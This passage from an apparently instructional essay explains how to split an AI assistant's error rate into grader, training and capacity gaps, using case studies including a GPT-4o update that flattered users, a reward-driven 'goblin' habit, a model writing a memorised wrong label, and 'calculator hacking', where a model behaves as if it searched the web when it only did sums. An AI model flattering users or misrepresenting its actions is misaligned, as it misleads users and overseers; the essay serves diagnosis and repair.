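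These intervals are slightly too wide, because differences between runs already include some of the randomness in individual answers. Still, a 6-point gap from a single pair of runs is convincing only if training is fairly stable. Verma (2026) calculates in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that with a standard deviation of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method and a 3-point gain takes 44. The developer should therefore repeat the original training at least once before paying for the answer sheets.

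The 3-point training shortfall is less certain. If the best policy corrects 8% of the prompts and breaks 5%, the choice of prompts alone gives an interval of ±2.2 points. Variation between training runs also affects the 14% figure. It doesn't affect the 11%, because a single good policy is enough to show what the class can do, even if training found it by luck. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the interval grows to ±3.0, so the shortfall is barely distinguishable from zero.

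The grader gap and the shortfall are also both calculated from the 14% figure. If an unlucky run had given 15% instead, the gap would have been 5 points and the shortfall 4. The developer can therefore be more confident about the 9-point total than about how it splits between the two.

### Why the best policy found may not be the best possible

Apart from sampling error, the 11% is an upper limit on the lowest error rate that a policy of this size can reach. If another training method later does better, the improvement counts as training shortfall instead of representation gap. The 3 points are therefore a minimum for the training shortfall and, if the floor is right, the 4 points are a maximum for the representation gap.

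A poor search makes a larger model look like a better investment than it is. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example of how far a measured best can fall short of what a model can do. In a test of making low-level code run faster, the model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard tools and instructions, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup. Anthropic took this as a sign that the tools were limiting the model more than any fundamental lack of ability did.

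The representation gap is the least certain of the four parts because mistakes in estimating the floor can shift it in either direction. If a closer search finds 15 of the 40 supposedly missing facts in the training data, the floor falls to 5.5% and the representation gap rises to 5.5 points. If the experts disagree more than the repeat labels indicated, the floor rises and the gap shrinks.

### How four mistakes would change the attribution

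Each row below repeats the example with one mistake in the measurements.

| | Grader gap | Training shortfall | Representation gap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The reference judgement shares the grader's blind spot | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The run with the new grader trains on 200 of the test prompts | 8.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 7 |
| The scoring software rejects right answers on 2% of prompts | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
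| No answer reaches the scoring software | 0 | 0 | 93 | 7 |

In the blind-spot row, the experts favor confident answers, as the reward model does, and accept 50 of the deployed policy's 200 errors. The new grader also rewards those errors, so the measured error rates are 15% and 14%.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real failure of this kind. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users and judged it partly by the same kind of ratings. Those ratings and its other tests looked good, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off.

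OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually. Restoring the previous model removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up reward. Retraining with every change except that reward would have tested the cause better, but it would have taken longer to help users.

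Training a policy on test prompts makes its measured error rate too low. If the run with the new grader includes 200 of them in training and gets them all right, its measured error rate drops from 14% to 11.2%, and an extra 2.8 points are wrongly attributed to the original grader. If the leak affects only the search for the best policy, it exaggerates the training shortfall and hides part of the representation gap. *CoTrace* stops a run if any training task has the same identifier as a test task, but a developer also has to look for reworded copies, which have different identifiers.

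When the scoring software rejects correct answers, every measured error rate rises. Because the developer estimated the floor separately, the extra errors are counted in the representation gap and look like inability. False negatives during training can also look like inability.

Anthropic's system card describes a geometry problem whose answer was 24 but whose training label was 48. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong labels. It also traced the "48" to an internal feature that was already active while the model was processing the question, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. Someone who read only the transcript might have suspected weak reasoning instead. To confirm that the label was the cause, a developer could correct it, retrain from the same starting model and see whether the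 behaviour disappears.

### When the model never learns how to submit an answer

Something close to the last row of the table happened during the CoTrace project. The researchers were training a model to complete terminal tasks, with a reward of one for success and zero for failure. In the first runs, the model never submitted an answer, so every attempt scored zero and training had nothing to reinforce.

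The model submitted nothing because its prompt didn't explain how to. The software discarded the template that explained each task and sent the model a raw description instead, and another setting replaced the only remaining message that mentioned how to submit. The limit on response length had seemed the likely cause because it cut off 88% of the attempts, but when a higher limit reduced that share to zero, the model still submitted nothing. After the researchers restored the template and corrected the working directory, the model began to earn rewards. In later training, the model and its supporting software together went from 78 to 90 solved tasks out of 102. Changes in the model's weights accounted for seven of the 12 extra tasks.

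Most of the tests in an attribution would have given misleading results. A perfect grader would still have had no submissions to grade, and hundreds of samples might have contained no success. A larger model would have received the same useless prompt. Scoring a known right answer might not have exposed the fault if the tester already knew how to submit it. The developer also has to read the exact text that reaches the model and check whether a person could complete the task from it alone.

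Partial faults are harder to notice. Verma describes a maths evaluation that cut off answers after 512 tokens and made a trained model look broken. With a longer limit, thinking mode off and stricter answer extraction, the model scored 90.5% and its starting model scored 89.5%. In another comparison, a 16.7-point gain became a 23.6-point loss when the evaluators switched on the model's thinking mode.

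A test can also differ from real use in several ways whose effects partly cancel. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it continue conversations that users had with an earlier model. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

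To find the source of the miss, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. The model and the kind of conversation were now the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the simulated environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. Without its effect, changes in the conversations would have made the worst prediction wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. A developer can run the same check by comparing the assistant's answers in the test setup with its answers to similar prompts in the live product.

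### How OpenAI traced a verbal habit to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a reward signal in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies.

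The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, so they could have caused the habit on their own. To test whether training contributed, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with those words. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, which suggests that it had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it.

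This is strong evidence that the reward favoured the habit, but weaker evidence about how much of the habit the reward caused, because the published account doesn't include a second training run with only that reward removed. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those instead. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would separate the two explanations.

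OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit, but this doesn't count against the diagnosis, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. A model trained entirely after both changes would be a fair test. The diagnosis would be incomplete if that model still had the habit, but even if it didn't, OpenAI wouldn't know whether removing the reward or filtering the data had the larger effect.

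### Choosing a remedy and testing the choice

Each part of the 20% supports a different remedy, and each remedy makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

| Result | Remedy | Result that would show the remedy was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader gap of 6 points | Collect better labels for the wrong answers that the reward model accepts, then retrain both models | The reward model accepts fewer wrong answers, but the policy's error rate stays near 20% |
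| Training shortfall of at least 3 points | Add approved examples or use the training method that reached 11% | Several new runs still average about 14% on new prompts |
| Representation gap of at most 4 points | Train a larger policy or give the model more room to reason | The larger policy does no better than 11%, or a policy of the original size comes close to 7% |
| 4 points of the floor from missing facts | Add a search engine, or accept "I don't know" and change the grader to match | The assistant still gives wrong answers when the fact is in front of it |
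| 3 points of the floor from split advice | Ask users about their priorities before recommending anything | Experts who know those priorities disagree as much as before |

The developer should improve the grader first. The grader's gap is the largest part of the error that the developer could remove without changing what the assistant can look up or what users must tell it, and the only one of the three that a direct experiment has clearly shown to be above zero. A larger policy could remove at most 4 points by closing the representation gap, and might also remove some of the shortfall. The gains from making both changes may not be additive, although in one CoTrace comparison new weights and new supporting software each added four solved tasks and together added eight.

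A new reward model will probably be less accurate than the experts' answer sheets, so the developer might expect it to close half the gap and lower the error rate to 17%. They should write that figure down before training starts. With four runs of each grader and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the interval for the improvement is about ±2.5 points, just narrow enough to distinguish a 3-point gain from none. If the error rate doesn't fall, the developer should first check whether the new reward model accepts fewer of the new policy's wrong answers. If it does, better labels have fixed the grader's measured fault but haven't improved the assistant, and the developer should next spend money on the training method that reached 11%.
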